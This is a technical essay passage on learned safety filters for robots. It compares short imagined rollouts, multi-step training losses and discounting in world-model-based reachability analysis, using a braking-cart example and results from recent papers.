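Suppose the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s. It needs 10 m to stop, so it will crash. In the world model, which overestimates the brakes, the cart travels 7.38 m during 20 steps of full braking and ends the rollout 1.6 m from the wall. If the program used the worst margin in this rollout as the safety value, the state would look comfortably safe. A better model would not help, because even with exact brakes the rollout would end before the crash, with the cart 1.5 m from the wall.

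The imagined cart is still moving at 4.75 m/s when the rollout ends, and the model predicts that it needs another 2.15 m to stop. Bootstrapping accounts for this distance by using the critic's value for the last state, which is 1.63 − 2.15 = −0.52. Taking the minimum carries that value back to the start, so the program detects the crash.

| Distance to wall | Worst margin in 20 imagined steps | With the critic's value at the end | True safety value |
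|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | −0.38 | −2.52 | −3.00 |
| 9 m | +1.63 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 9.7 m | +2.33 | +0.18 | −0.30 |

Every starting distance between 7.4 m and 10 m is a false safe without the critic, but only those between 9.5 m and 10 m are with it. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the same danger for sums of rewards. Branched rollouts greatly reduce the accumulated reward error, but in the extreme case the learned policy optimises only for the states where it starts, without accounting for the future.

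In the last row of the table, bootstrapping doesn't correct the estimate. The value is positive even though the real cart, starting from 9.7 m, hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. The total error is 48 cm, the same as with full-length rollouts. After 20 steps, the imagined cart is farther from the wall and slower than the real one would be, which accounts for 37 cm. The critic also overestimates the braking still to come, which accounts for the other 11 cm. With one-step rollouts, the imagined path accounts for 2.5 cm and the critic for 45 cm. Shortening the rollout moves the bias from the imagined path to the critic, because the critic learned from the same model.

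The case for short rollouts would be much stronger if the critic had learned from something other than the model. With a critic that was exact for the real cart, a one-step rollout would reduce the error from 48 cm to 2.5 cm, while a 20-step rollout would reduce it only to 37 cm. Training on real transitions from the replay buffer would make the critic more accurate, since any recording of the cart braking contains the true deceleration.

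Seo and colleagues compared safety filters trained with and without imagined rollouts on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filter trained without them used conservative Q-learning, which learns from recorded transitions and lowers the value of actions that the data do not support. Over 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed in 33% of runs with this filter, in 30% with a standard latent safety filter trained on imagined rollouts, and in 41% with no filter. The three-point difference between the two filters is only about 1.5 standard errors. The conservative penalty also makes the comparison an imperfect test of rollout length, but on this task imagined rollouts seem to have added little to the recorded data.

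### Where no recorded state is near enough

Short rollouts reach only a little beyond the recorded transitions. If the cart's recordings stop at 6 m/s and it can accelerate at 2 m/s², a 20-step rollout can reach at most 8 m/s. The replay buffer then contains nothing at 10 m/s, so the critic's value there is an extrapolation. A 40-step rollout could reach 10 m/s, but with more accumulated drift. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* raises the general concern that branched rollouts, which are short by construction, may not visit the same kinds of states as long ones.

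A mismatch between the rollouts' starting states and the states the policy visits matters less for a safety value than for the return of a particular policy, because a backup can be correct even at states the final policy rarely visits. But the starting states must be close enough to danger for the critic to learn where the boundary is.

Safety recordings often contain the least data near the border of the dangerous region. In one of their car experiments, Seo and colleagues trained on 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided the obstacle and every state from which a collision was unavoidable, plus 50 trajectories of random driving. Most rollouts from such data start in safe states, so the model has to imagine the car entering the dangerous region, where the model has the least training data. Capping the rollout length doesn't protect against a bad prediction at that border, because the "teleporting"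 car needs only one imagined step to escape a failure that would have been certain in reality.

More of the short rollouts could start from observations recorded just before failures. This would put more of them where they are useful, but it requires recording enough near-failures first.

### Looking ahead at runtime

A safety filter can make the same trade-off while the robot operates. A *finite look-ahead shield* simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of further steps, usually under a backup policy. It blocks the action if the imagined path enters the failure set or if the critic gives the last state a negative value. Seo and Bajcsy list rollout-based prediction alongside reachability as an established way to build a safety filter. Nakamura and colleagues use the one-step case as their runtime check. The look-ahead restarts from each new observation, so drift can build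 up for only $H$ steps, the length of the look-ahead.

The non-expansive property of the minimum gives a bound on the error of such a check. Let $d_k$ be the drift after $k$ steps and $\delta$ the critic's largest error. If no prediction is random and the shield picks the best plan, its value differs from the true one by at most

$$\max\Big\{L_\ell \max_{k<H} d_k,\;\; L_V\, d_H + \delta\Big\},$$

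where $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ are the Lipschitz constants of the margin function and the true safety value. The first entry covers failures within the look-ahead, and the critic's error plays no part in it. The second covers everything later, and here a longer look-ahead adds drift to whatever error the critic already has. With both constants equal to 1, a one-step error of 0.01 and dynamics that neither stretch nor shrink differences, 20 steps add up to 0.2.

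Looking further ahead therefore helps when the critic is poor and the model is good, but it does not correct an error that the two share. For the cart at 9.7 m, a 20-step look-ahead and a direct query to the converged critic both return +0.18, but the look-ahead takes 20 calls to the model.

Training can use the same construction by replacing the one-step target with several imagined steps followed by the critic's value. Janner and colleagues tested the reward version, called *value expansion*, on Hopper and found that a single imagined step was surprisingly competitive with longer rollouts.

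### Letting uncertainty set the length

A fixed cap sets the same maximum rollout length in thoroughly recorded parts of the room as in barely recorded ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each rollout run for as long as the model seems reliable. The model is an ensemble of networks trained on different resamplings of the data, and each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state. After every imagined step, the program computes the *ensemble disagreement*, the spread among these predictions. If the disagreement is below a threshold, the program stores the transition and continues. Otherwise, it discards the transition and ends the rollout.

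The threshold comes from the model's behaviour near real data. In each round, the program starts many rollouts from real states and records the disagreement after the first step. It averages the 95th percentile of these values over all rounds so far and multiplies the result by a factor that the user chooses. With a factor of 1, a rollout may continue as long as the disagreement stays roughly within its usual range one step from a real state.

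On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, this method learned substantially faster than Janner and colleagues' original, especially on the more complex robots. But the factor had to be moderate. A high factor let the policy exploit model errors. Rollouts could also be too short, even with a good stopping rule. A low factor also destabilised learning, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to rollouts that covered too narrow a range of states.

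They also kept a hard limit of 10 steps, because the threshold limits the error of each step but not the total. In their bound on lost return, with a discount factor near 1, ten steps with errors at the threshold contribute 55 times the per-step error, and 25 steps contribute 325 times. That growth comes from summing rewards, whereas a safety value takes a minimum, so this argument for a very low step limit is weaker for safety filters.

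The discarded transitions are a bigger problem for a filter that learns from fixed recordings. A robot that keeps collecting data may later visit the uncertain region and fill the gap. With fixed recordings the gap stays, so the critic has to extrapolate across it, and the maximum over actions favours whichever extrapolated value looks safest. Seo and colleagues avoid this by counting an overly uncertain transition as a failure, so the critic learns a negative value there.

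Both uses of disagreement can miss drift. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that their program cannot detect when the real process would have left the region where the model is accurate. It checks only the imagined path, on the assumption that the real one stays close, and drift can make that assumption false. Networks trained on the same recordings can also share a bias. If every member of the ensemble predicts that the cart brakes at 5.25 m/s², they agree at every step and the rollout never stops early. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, too, ensemble disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

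Defenders of short rollouts have two reasonable replies. First, a fixed cap doesn't depend on the signal, so it still limits drift when the ensemble is confidently wrong. Second, engineers can choose the cap using held-out recordings. They encode a recorded observation, run the model forward with the recorded actions, and compare each imagined latent with the encoding of the real observation at that step. They then set the cap where the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. This test can expose a bias that all the networks share, but only for actions like the recorded ones, and the safety policy may prefer others. Neither the cap nor the test removes the bias that passes through chained backups.

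## The case for training models on many-step predictions

Short rollouts leave the world model unchanged, so every imagined transition keeps its bias. Multi-step training is meant to improve the model itself. Its supporters attribute drift to a mismatch between training and use. Under teacher forcing, the model receives only encoded latents as inputs, but in an imagined rollout it receives its own predictions. They propose having the model predict several steps from its own outputs during training and comparing the results with the recording. If this improves individual predictions, it reduces both the drift and the bias that passes through chained backups.

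### One-step and K-step losses

Let $\hat f$ be the latent dynamics and $z_t$ the latent encoded from a recorded observation. Teacher forcing minimises the average one-step error over the recordings:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

A *multi-step loss* starts from one encoded latent and then gives the model only the recorded actions:

$$\hat z_t = z_t, \qquad \hat z_{t+k} = \hat f(\hat z_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big\|\hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k}\big\|^2.$$

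The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and set how much each step counts. With $K = 1$, the two losses are identical.

In the braking cart example, a many-step loss makes it easier to detect that the model overestimates the brakes. Suppose the loss compares only positions, which a camera measures to within 1 cm. If the model starts from the correct speed, its position error after one step is 0.3 mm, too small to distinguish from measurement error without averaging over a great deal of data. The error grows to 2 cm after 8 steps and 12.5 cm after 20, which is easy to detect.

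*UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a more extreme failure of teacher forcing. In its latent predictor, the part that responds to actions shrank to about 3% of the size of the part that does not, so the model predicted nearly the same next latent for every action. The recorded observations already contained the effects of the actions, so the loss did not penalise ignoring them. A safety filter built on such a model could not distinguish a hard push from easing off. Ignoring actions should increase the loss more in a K-step rollout, where no new observation arrives to reveal their effects.

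One-step accuracy may also be a weak guide to how well a model supports decisions. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reaches that conclusion on three simulated tasks, although its models differ only by five extra epochs of training.

### Gradients, cost and moving targets

To train on the K-step loss, a program needs the gradient of each imagined latent with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. The same weights act at every step, and the effect of an early step passes through all the later ones:

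$$\frac{d\hat z_{t+k}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial \theta} + J\,\frac{d\hat z_{t+k-1}}{d\theta}.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of $\hat f$ with respect to its input latent. It can stretch a difference by at most the Lipschitz constant $L$, so this gradient can grow in the same way as the drift. After $k$ steps, both the gradient and the drift can reach $S_k = (L^k - 1)/(L - 1)$ times their one-step bounds. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to their product, so it can grow by a factor of $S_k^2$. At $L = 1.1$, that factor is 131 for 8 steps and about 9,700 for 25. A few long-range terms can then outweigh the others and make training unstable.

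Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the same growth factor to choose the weights in *Beyond a single latent space*. Setting $w_k$ proportional to $1/S_k^2$ would give every step the same worst-case share of the loss. But they don't measure $L$, and they use a simpler family, $w_k \propto e^{-\alpha k}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5.

Another option is to stop the gradient after each call to the model, which Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) mention in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. Their library trains world models that predict latents without reconstructing images. Stopping the gradient keeps it from exploding, but training no longer adjusts early predictions to reduce the errors they cause later.

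Losses over more steps also take more computation. Under teacher forcing, a program can compute the predictions for a whole recording in parallel, because it already has every input. A $K$-step rollout has to run in sequence, and the program must store the intermediate results of all $K$ calls until it has computed the gradients. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes the growth in computation as linear in $K$.

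Latents are harder training targets than physical states. A recorded joint angle stays the same throughout training, but an encoded latent changes whenever the encoder does. The encoder can also lower the loss by making latents easier to predict. If it maps every image to the same vector, predictions are perfect at any $K$ but the latents are useless, a failure called *representation collapse*. Researchers prevent this by freezing the encoder or by adding a regulariser, a loss term that keeps the latents spread out. Terver and colleagues' best model succeeded 97% of the time in a navigation task, and leaving out either of two such terms lowered its success rate by about 50 percentage points.

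A partial collapse could be worse for a safety filter because it would be harder to notice. A long training horizon may lead the encoder to drop details that are hard to predict many steps ahead, possibly including the position of the sweets inside the bag.

### Early versions

In 2015, Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell introduced Data as Demonstrator, which rolls the model along a recording, pairs each imagined state with the real state that came next, and adds these pairs to the training data. This teaches the model to return to the recorded path. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* that such methods treat the imagined states as fixed data, even though they depend on the model's own weights. As a result, no gradient passes back through the chain to the prediction that first went wrong.

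For the cart, this produces false training data. After 20 steps of braking from 10 m/s, the imagined cart is moving at 4.75 m/s and is 12.5 cm behind the real one. One step later, the real cart is also moving at 4.75 m/s. The new pair therefore teaches the model that a cart under full braking covers 37 cm in one step without slowing down. A real cart in that state would cover 23 cm and slow to 4.5 m/s. Pulling predictions back to the recorded path makes sense when the imagined latent matches no real situation, but it does harm when the latent is a possible state with its own correct successor. Passing gradients through the chain lets training correct the braking estimate itself, although the loss still partly pulls predictions back to the recorded path.

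*Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) compared whole sequences of imagined and observed states. A recurrent network summarised the imagined states, and the loss penalised the distance between that summary and a summary of the observed states. The method was applied to both latent and physical states. Two summaries can be close even when individual states differ, so the method suits a reward summed over time better than a safety value that depends on the single worst moment.

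Also in 2019, Hafner and colleagues presented PlaNet, an agent that plans inside a recurrent state-space model. They proposed *latent overshooting*, which extends the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss to predictions several steps ahead. This trains the distribution imagined after $k$ steps to move towards the one the encoder infers from the real observation at that time. For predictions beyond one step, they blocked the gradient into the encoded latents so that the predictions had to adapt to the encodings. Several of the model designs they tried benefited, but the recurrent state-space model did not need it, and their final agent left it out. Some latent safety filters also use a recurrent state-space model, but PlaNet replanned after every observation, which gives drift less time to matter than in a filter's training rollouts.

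### Predicting the distant state directly

In 2019, Asadi and colleagues followed their error bound with a different remedy, the *multi-step model*. It takes the current state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the final state in one call. It never receives its own prediction as an input, so errors cannot compound in the usual way. The difficulty is instead getting enough training data, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and a car with just three steering commands already has 243 sequences of five steps.

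Two recent latent models revive this idea. VLWM predicts the outcome of action sequences of varying length, and Fast-LeWM predicts the outcomes of every prefix of a sequence in parallel. Zhao and colleagues compare them with LeWM, which learns from one-step transitions, on goals taken from 100 steps later in a recording. In TwoRoom, where an agent must navigate through a doorway, LeWM reached 27% of goals, Fast-LeWM 39% and VLWM 68%. In PushT, where it must push a T-shaped block into place, LeWM did best with 20%, ahead of VLWM with 12% and Fast-LeWM with 9.5%. The VLWM figures come from its own paper and may reflect a different test procedure.

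Direct prediction could shorten the chain of backups. With a five-step model, information about a failure 14 steps away would pass through three backups instead of 14. But a model that outputs only the fifth state could miss a collision at the third, so the program would also need the margins at the steps in between, which Fast-LeWM's parallel predictions would supply.

### Results on physical states

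The most ambitious demonstration is *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which trains a recurrent network to predict joint positions, speeds, torques and contacts from 32 steps of real history. It predicts $K = 8$ steps, or 0.16 seconds at 50 steps a second, and training weights every step equally. On manipulation and walking tasks, the paper compares this network with the same network and three other designs, all trained with teacher forcing. The 8-step version had the lowest rollout error on every task, though the paper only plots the errors and doesn't tabulate them.

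Much of the advantage of Li, Krause and Hutter's design came from the training loss. When they trained a recurrent state-space model on its own predictions too, it did about as well. This seems to conflict with PlaNet's result, but PlaNet's test measured the reward its agent earned, while this comparison measured prediction error. Transformers were limited by graphics-card memory.

The model remained usable well beyond the 8 steps it was trained to predict. A walking policy trained on 100-step (two-second) imagined rollouts transferred to real four-legged and humanoid robots. It scored 0.90 for following speed commands on hardware, the same as a policy trained in a conventional physics simulator. However, multi-step training did not remove the optimism that comes from searching for the best action. Early in training, imagined rewards exceeded the true ones because the policy exploited small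 errors in the model. When the policy and model continued to learn together in simulation, the robot failed more than 20 times on average.

The contact-prediction part of this loss would be useful in a safety filter. Li, Krause and Hutter also train the model to predict contacts from its own imagined states, including the ground contact that counts as a fall. A latent filter's margin classifier could similarly learn from both imagined and encoded latents, with labels from the real frames. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the multi-step loss to learning from fixed recordings, which is how most latent safety filters learn.

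Benechehab and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on eight datasets recorded from three simulated systems. They trained the same network with $K$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, tuned the weights for each, and added measurement noise to some of the data. The scores below are the share of variation in the true states that the model predicts, averaged over every horizon from 1 to 100 steps, so a perfect model scores 1.

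| Recordings | Noise | $K = 1$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, random actions | none | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Cart-pole, random actions | 2% | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Swimmer, random actions | none | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| Two-legged runner, half-trained policy | none | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Two-legged runner, half-trained policy | 2% | 0.718 | 0.702 |

Training on many-step predictions helps most when the data are noisy, and a one-dimensional example shows why. In it, the state shrinks by a factor $\theta$ at each step, and each measurement has noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the starting state $s$ is known, the one-step estimate of $\theta$ has variance $\sigma^2/s^2$. The two-step estimate is the square root of the second measurement divided by $s$, so its variance is about $\sigma^2/(4\theta^2 s^2)$ when the noise is small. At $\theta = 0.9$, that is 31% of the one-step variance. The advantage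 disappears when $\theta$ falls below ½, because too little of the signal remains after the second step.

Better predictions brought only small gains in control. On the cart-pole task without noise, a policy trained with the one-step model earned a return of nearly 700. Models with $K = 2$ and $K = 4$ did slightly better, but the model with $K = 10$ did not. With 1% noise, the multi-step models chosen for prediction accuracy brought no improvement. Benechehab and colleagues got a marginal gain only when they tuned the weights for return instead.

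### Results on latents and video

Latent models have mostly used shorter training rollouts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trains an action-conditioned predictor on top of a frozen video encoder by adding a two-step rollout loss to the teacher-forcing loss. *ACWM-RM* (2026) follows the same scheme, with equal weights and gradients that pass through the first prediction. Freezing the encoder prevents collapse, and using only two steps ($K = 2$) keeps the gradient chain short. Terver and colleagues, who also train the encoder, found that on videos of moving digits the predicted latents best supported a detection task when $K$ was near 4.

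To measure prediction in TwoRoom, Zhao and colleagues decoded the agent's position from latents predicted 10 model steps ahead, where each model step covers five environment steps. They measured planning by counting how often a planner reached goals 100 environment steps away.

| Training steps $K$ | Position error after 10 steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 pixels | 32% |
| 5 | 5.7 pixels | 69% |
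| 10 | 8.9 pixels | 37% |

Training on 10 steps gave worse 10-step predictions than training on 5, so matching the loss to the intended use was not enough. The loss weights also mattered, with success at $K = 5$ rising from 54% with equal weights to 69% with exponentially decaying ones. These figures are averages over three runs of the planner and have no error bars.

The decaying weights put 43% of the loss on the first step and only 6% on the fifth, so the weighted average prediction length is 2.1 steps. Benechehab and colleagues' best weights for $K = 10$ give an average of 2.1 to 2.7 steps, depending on the noise. On Zhao and colleagues' other tasks, the average ranges from 1.9 to 4.7 steps. In these experiments, multi-step training worked best as a correction to the one-step loss, even when the models were used for much longer rollouts.

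Adding a different loss can sometimes work as well as adding a multi-step loss. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that training with a combined one-step and multi-step loss gave perfect success in balancing a pole with all three controllers tested. Training with a loss based on recovering the action from successive latents gave the same result.

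The problem is larger in video models because each generated clip becomes the input for the next. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train such a model on its own rollouts. The model generates several futures of varying length from the same imagined state. The method ranks them by visual fidelity across the camera views, and training makes the better ones more likely. Because it needs only a score for each clip, it can avoid sending gradients back through the whole video. But a few spilled sweets cover very few pixels, so a video can score well without showing them.

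### Random futures, weaker single steps and missing data

A K-step loss can train the model to average futures that should stay separate. Suppose a block pushed at its edge falls left half the time and right half the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the two, and the margin classifier may label it a standing block. A one-step loss also leads to averaging, but the two futures are still close together after one step.

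Letting the model draw random outcomes doesn't solve this. If a state takes an independent random step of variance $s^2$ each time, a model with the correct randomness has an expected squared error of $2Ks^2$ after $K$ steps, because its path and the recorded one vary independently. A model that always predicts the mean has an expected error of only $Ks^2$, so a squared-error loss favours the model that leaves out the randomness. When Benechehab and colleagues instead trained a probabilistic model with a likelihood-based loss, it predicted poorly at longer horizons, and they suspect that it underestimated the variance.

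Multi-step training can also make single-step predictions worse. In the one-dimensional example, a loss on the second step alone cannot distinguish $\theta$ from $-\theta$, since both have the same square. A model with the wrong sign predicts every second state correctly but puts the others on the opposite side of zero. A safety value takes the worst margin along the path, so errors in those intermediate states can change it. Adding a one-step term to the loss removes the ambiguity, but multi-step training can still increase the one-step error. In a small network that Benechehab and colleagues studied, the one-step error was lowest when the one-step loss had all the weight.

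That trade-off may still be worthwhile for a latent safety filter, because nearly all the transitions it trains on start from imagined latents, which teacher forcing never uses as inputs. Training on many-step predictions could slightly reduce accuracy on encoded latents but improve it more on imagined ones. Checking this requires more than the one-step error on recordings, which measures accuracy only on encoded latents.

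Missing data are a harder limit, because the rollouts in a K-step loss follow recorded actions and so contain no example of an action that the robot never tried. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) trained models to convergence on all the data from earlier policies, but the error on new data from the current policy barely fell. They improved the results by giving more weight to data from similar policies, which requires having such data. A loss over more steps would not have stopped the simulated car from "teleporting" out of a region that no recording covered.

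### Untested on safety values

In their standard form, DINO-WM and the recurrent state-space model both learn from one-step losses. No published study seems to have trained a safety value on the same recordings with and without a multi-step loss. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) comes closest. Its safety shield uses latent predictions 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead under candidate actions. Each prediction starts from the encoding of a real observation early in training, and from the model's previous prediction later on, to reduce the mismatch that compounds over a rollout. But good predictions up to two seconds ahead don't show what happens to a value learned through a long chain of backups.

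The indirect evidence favours including a modest multi-step term in the training loss. Such terms have reduced rollout error on several physical and latent systems, and closer agreement between imagined and encoded latents should make the margin classifier more reliable. The number of false safes this would remove is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the recordings, classifier and critic fixed, vary only $K$, and check the learned values against real outcomes.

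### Predicting values instead of latents

A rival view is that one-step and multi-step losses both measure the wrong thing, because a model may only need to accurately predict the features of the future that affect a decision. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, planning began to fail at long horizons even though multi-step error was lower there. Zhao and colleagues saw success rise from 81% to 93.5% after changing how their model represents action sequences, although its one-step and six-step prediction errors increased.

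Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, take this idea furthest. They build on value prediction networks, from 2017, and on the *value equivalence principle*, from 2020. Under that principle, two models are equally good for a set of value functions if they lead to the same backups, even when they predict different states. In VPFlow, an agent learns to reach goals from recordings. If a recording reaches goal $g$ after $d$ steps, the return from the starting state is

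$$R = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma},$$

which amounts to a discounted count of the steps. Training rolls the model forward under the recorded actions and penalises the gap between the value of each imagined latent and this known return. No term compares the imagined latent with the encoded one.

On 17 sets of recordings with physical states, VPFlow averaged 63.2% success, compared with 32.9% for the strongest comparable baseline. On 13 sets with images, the averages were 37.6% and 27.5%. VPFlow also uses a different policy and planner, so these gains may not be due to the loss alone. In a more direct test of the loss, adding latent prediction back into training lowered success even though latent error fell by orders of magnitude.

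The theory of safety values partly supports this view. The fixed-point bound depends on latent error only through its effect on the value of the next state. A model could make large errors that leave that value unchanged, such as getting the colour of the table wrong, without creating any false safes. A loss on values would focus training on the errors that affect the bound.

The method is hard to apply to safety values because recordings don't contain them. The number of steps to a goal can be counted from a recording, but the worst margin in a recording depends on the actions the robot took. If someone yanks the bag and the sweets spill, the moment before the yank would get a negative target, even though a gentler lift would have kept it safe. The critic could supply better targets, but it would have to learn together with the world model, and the two could then share their errors. Matching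 the predicted margins to the recorded ones at each of the $K$ steps avoids this circularity because people have labelled the failures, but it still teaches the model only about recorded actions.

A value-predictive model would also depend on one definition of failure. If failure means spilling sweets, the model's latents may discard anything irrelevant to that, such as a cup of coffee at the edge of the table. AnySafe lets users add new failures at runtime, so its latents need to retain information about objects like the cup.

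## The case for discounting, and what it does to the safe set

Discounting gives distant predictions less weight because they are poor, whereas multi-step training tries to make them accurate. The latent safety filters described so far all discount already, but mainly because learning can settle on the wrong value without a discount. The same parameter, $\gamma$, is therefore used for two purposes that require different settings.

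### Why learning needs a discount

Suppose the blocks in the toppling task have settled safely, with a margin of +1, and the robot can leave them alone. The undiscounted backup then sets $V = \min\{+1, V\}$. The right answer is +1, but 0.3 and −5 also satisfy the equation. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that a whole value function can get stuck this way. If every state has the same value, and that value is below the lowest possible margin, no backup will change it.

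On a grid, engineers avoid the problem by starting from the margin function, from which repeated backups converge to the correct value. A good starting point isn't enough for a neural network, because its approximation errors keep moving the estimates during training.

The discounted avoid backup of Fisac and colleagues removes the ambiguity by mixing a share $1-\gamma$ of the present margin into every update. For the settled blocks, the backup becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\min\{+1, V\}$, whose only solution is +1. Because this backup is a contraction, they could apply standard reinforcement learning to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than exact methods can handle. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies the discount on the grounds that the undiscounted backup is not a contraction.

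Any $\gamma$ below 1 guarantees convergence, but convergence is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the critic has wrongly marked the settled blocks as unsafe, removing 90% of that error takes 15 backups at $\gamma = 0.85$ and about 23,000 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative discounted backup with a tighter contraction, which can converge faster.

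### Less weight on distant predictions

The other argument for discounting is that it reduces the effect of model error. An error in the value of a state $k$ steps ahead changes the present value by at most $\gamma^k$ times its size. For a state 25 steps ahead, that factor is 0.9975 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, 0.78 at 0.99 and 0.28 at 0.95. The fixed-point bound on the value's error also shrinks, because its factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9,999, 99 and 19 for the same three values of $\gamma$.

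The best theoretical support comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines its task. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates their result. Let $H_0$ be the effective horizon of the task and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the one used for planning. The return that the planner loses by using the learned model and the shorter horizon is, with high probability, at most

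$$R_{\max}\big(H_0 - H + 2cH^2\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The number $c$ reflects the model's sampling error and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the model learns from $n$ samples of each transition. The term $H_0 - H$ is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and $2cH^2$ is the cost of trusting the model.

If $c$ is treated as a constant, the bound is smallest at $H = 1/(4c)$. With $c = 0.01$, the best planning horizon is 25 steps, and doubling the best horizon takes four times as much data. But $c$ also rises slowly with $\gamma$, because it depends on how many different policies could be optimal. At $\gamma = 0$, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in the predicted transitions cannot mislead it. A longer horizon gives it more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that looks good because of the model's errors.

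The experiments agree with the theory. Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate discount factors worked best, and that the best one rose as the model learned from more trajectories. *POMRL* (2022) also found that the best discount factor rose with more samples, and that it rose when the learner put more weight on accurate prior knowledge of the transitions.

The result does not carry over to safety values, because the $H^2$ comes from adding up rewards and a safety value takes a minimum. The consequences of too short a horizon also differ, since a planner misses some reward while a safety filter may fail to detect a crash.

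### Opposite effects on avoiding and reaching

Hsu and colleagues extended the discount to tasks with a target. With positive values meaning success, their backup is

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(z), r(z)\} + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max\big\{r(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The quantity $1-\gamma$ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode ends at the current step. This explains why discounting distorts the values for avoiding failure and for reaching a target in opposite directions. If the episode ends before the robot has either failed or reached its target, the robot has succeeded at avoiding failure but not at reaching the target.

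The proof takes a few lines. Write $T$ for the undiscounted avoid backup and $T_\gamma$ for the discounted one. The minimum in $T$ keeps $TV$ at or below $\ell$, so

$$T_\gamma V = (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma\,TV \;\ge\; TV.$$

Now let $V$ be the true safety value, for which $TV = V$. One discounted backup gives $T_\gamma V \ge V$. Raising the values of the next states never lowers the result of a backup, so further discounted backups can only raise the function or leave it unchanged. They converge to the discounted value $V_\gamma$, and therefore $V_\gamma \ge V$ in every state. A state with a positive true value keeps it, and some doomed states may become positive as well. **The discounted avoid value enlarges the safe set.**

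For the reach-avoid backup $R$, the inequality turns round. Continuing is optional, so $RV$ is never below $\min\{\ell, r\}$, and

$$R_\gamma V = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell, r\} + \gamma\,RV \;\le\; RV.$$

The same steps give $V_\gamma \le V$. **The discounted reach-avoid value shrinks the set of states judged able to succeed.**

Published proofs agree with both directions once the sign conventions are matched. Akametalu and colleagues also treat positive values as safe, and they prove the avoid inequality for a slightly different discounted value. Hsu and colleagues treat negative values as success, so their discounted reach-avoid value lies above the true one, but it also marks fewer states as successes. They prove that the set of states marked as successes grows as $\gamma$ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set.

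Suppose the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure $N$ steps ahead, where it drops to −1. The discounted avoid value is then $1 - 2\gamma^N$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a state 14 steps before failure, as in the toppling-blocks sequence, would have a value of about +0.02 and count as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The value is negative only if failure is at most 13 steps away at $\gamma = 0.95$, 68 steps at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.9999.

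If the robot can safely reach a target in $N$ steps, and scores −1 before arrival and +1 on arrival, the discounted value is $2\gamma^N - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, this value is negative for a 14-step task, so the robot would wrongly judge the task impossible. That error reduces performance but does not cause an accident.

Hsu and colleagues present this caution as an advantage for safe learning, but it holds only for the exact solution of the discounted equation. They trained neural networks on the true dynamics of simulated systems, without a world model, and the networks still predicted success from states where the learned policy failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. For the simple car, they reduced the rate to zero by simulating the learned policy forward and using the outcome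 instead of the network's value. This works because the simulator is accurate, which a world model may not be.

### The braking cart with a discount

As the cart brakes from 10 m/s, its margin, the distance to the wall, shrinks at every step, so the minimum in the backup always selects the next state's value. Unrolling the backup gives

$$V_\gamma = D - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k s_k,$$

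where $D$ is the starting distance and $s_k$ is the distance covered after $k$ steps. The true safety value subtracts the full stopping distance of 10 m. The discounted one subtracts a weighted average of the distances covered along the way, which is always smaller. The table gives the starting distance beyond which the value is positive.

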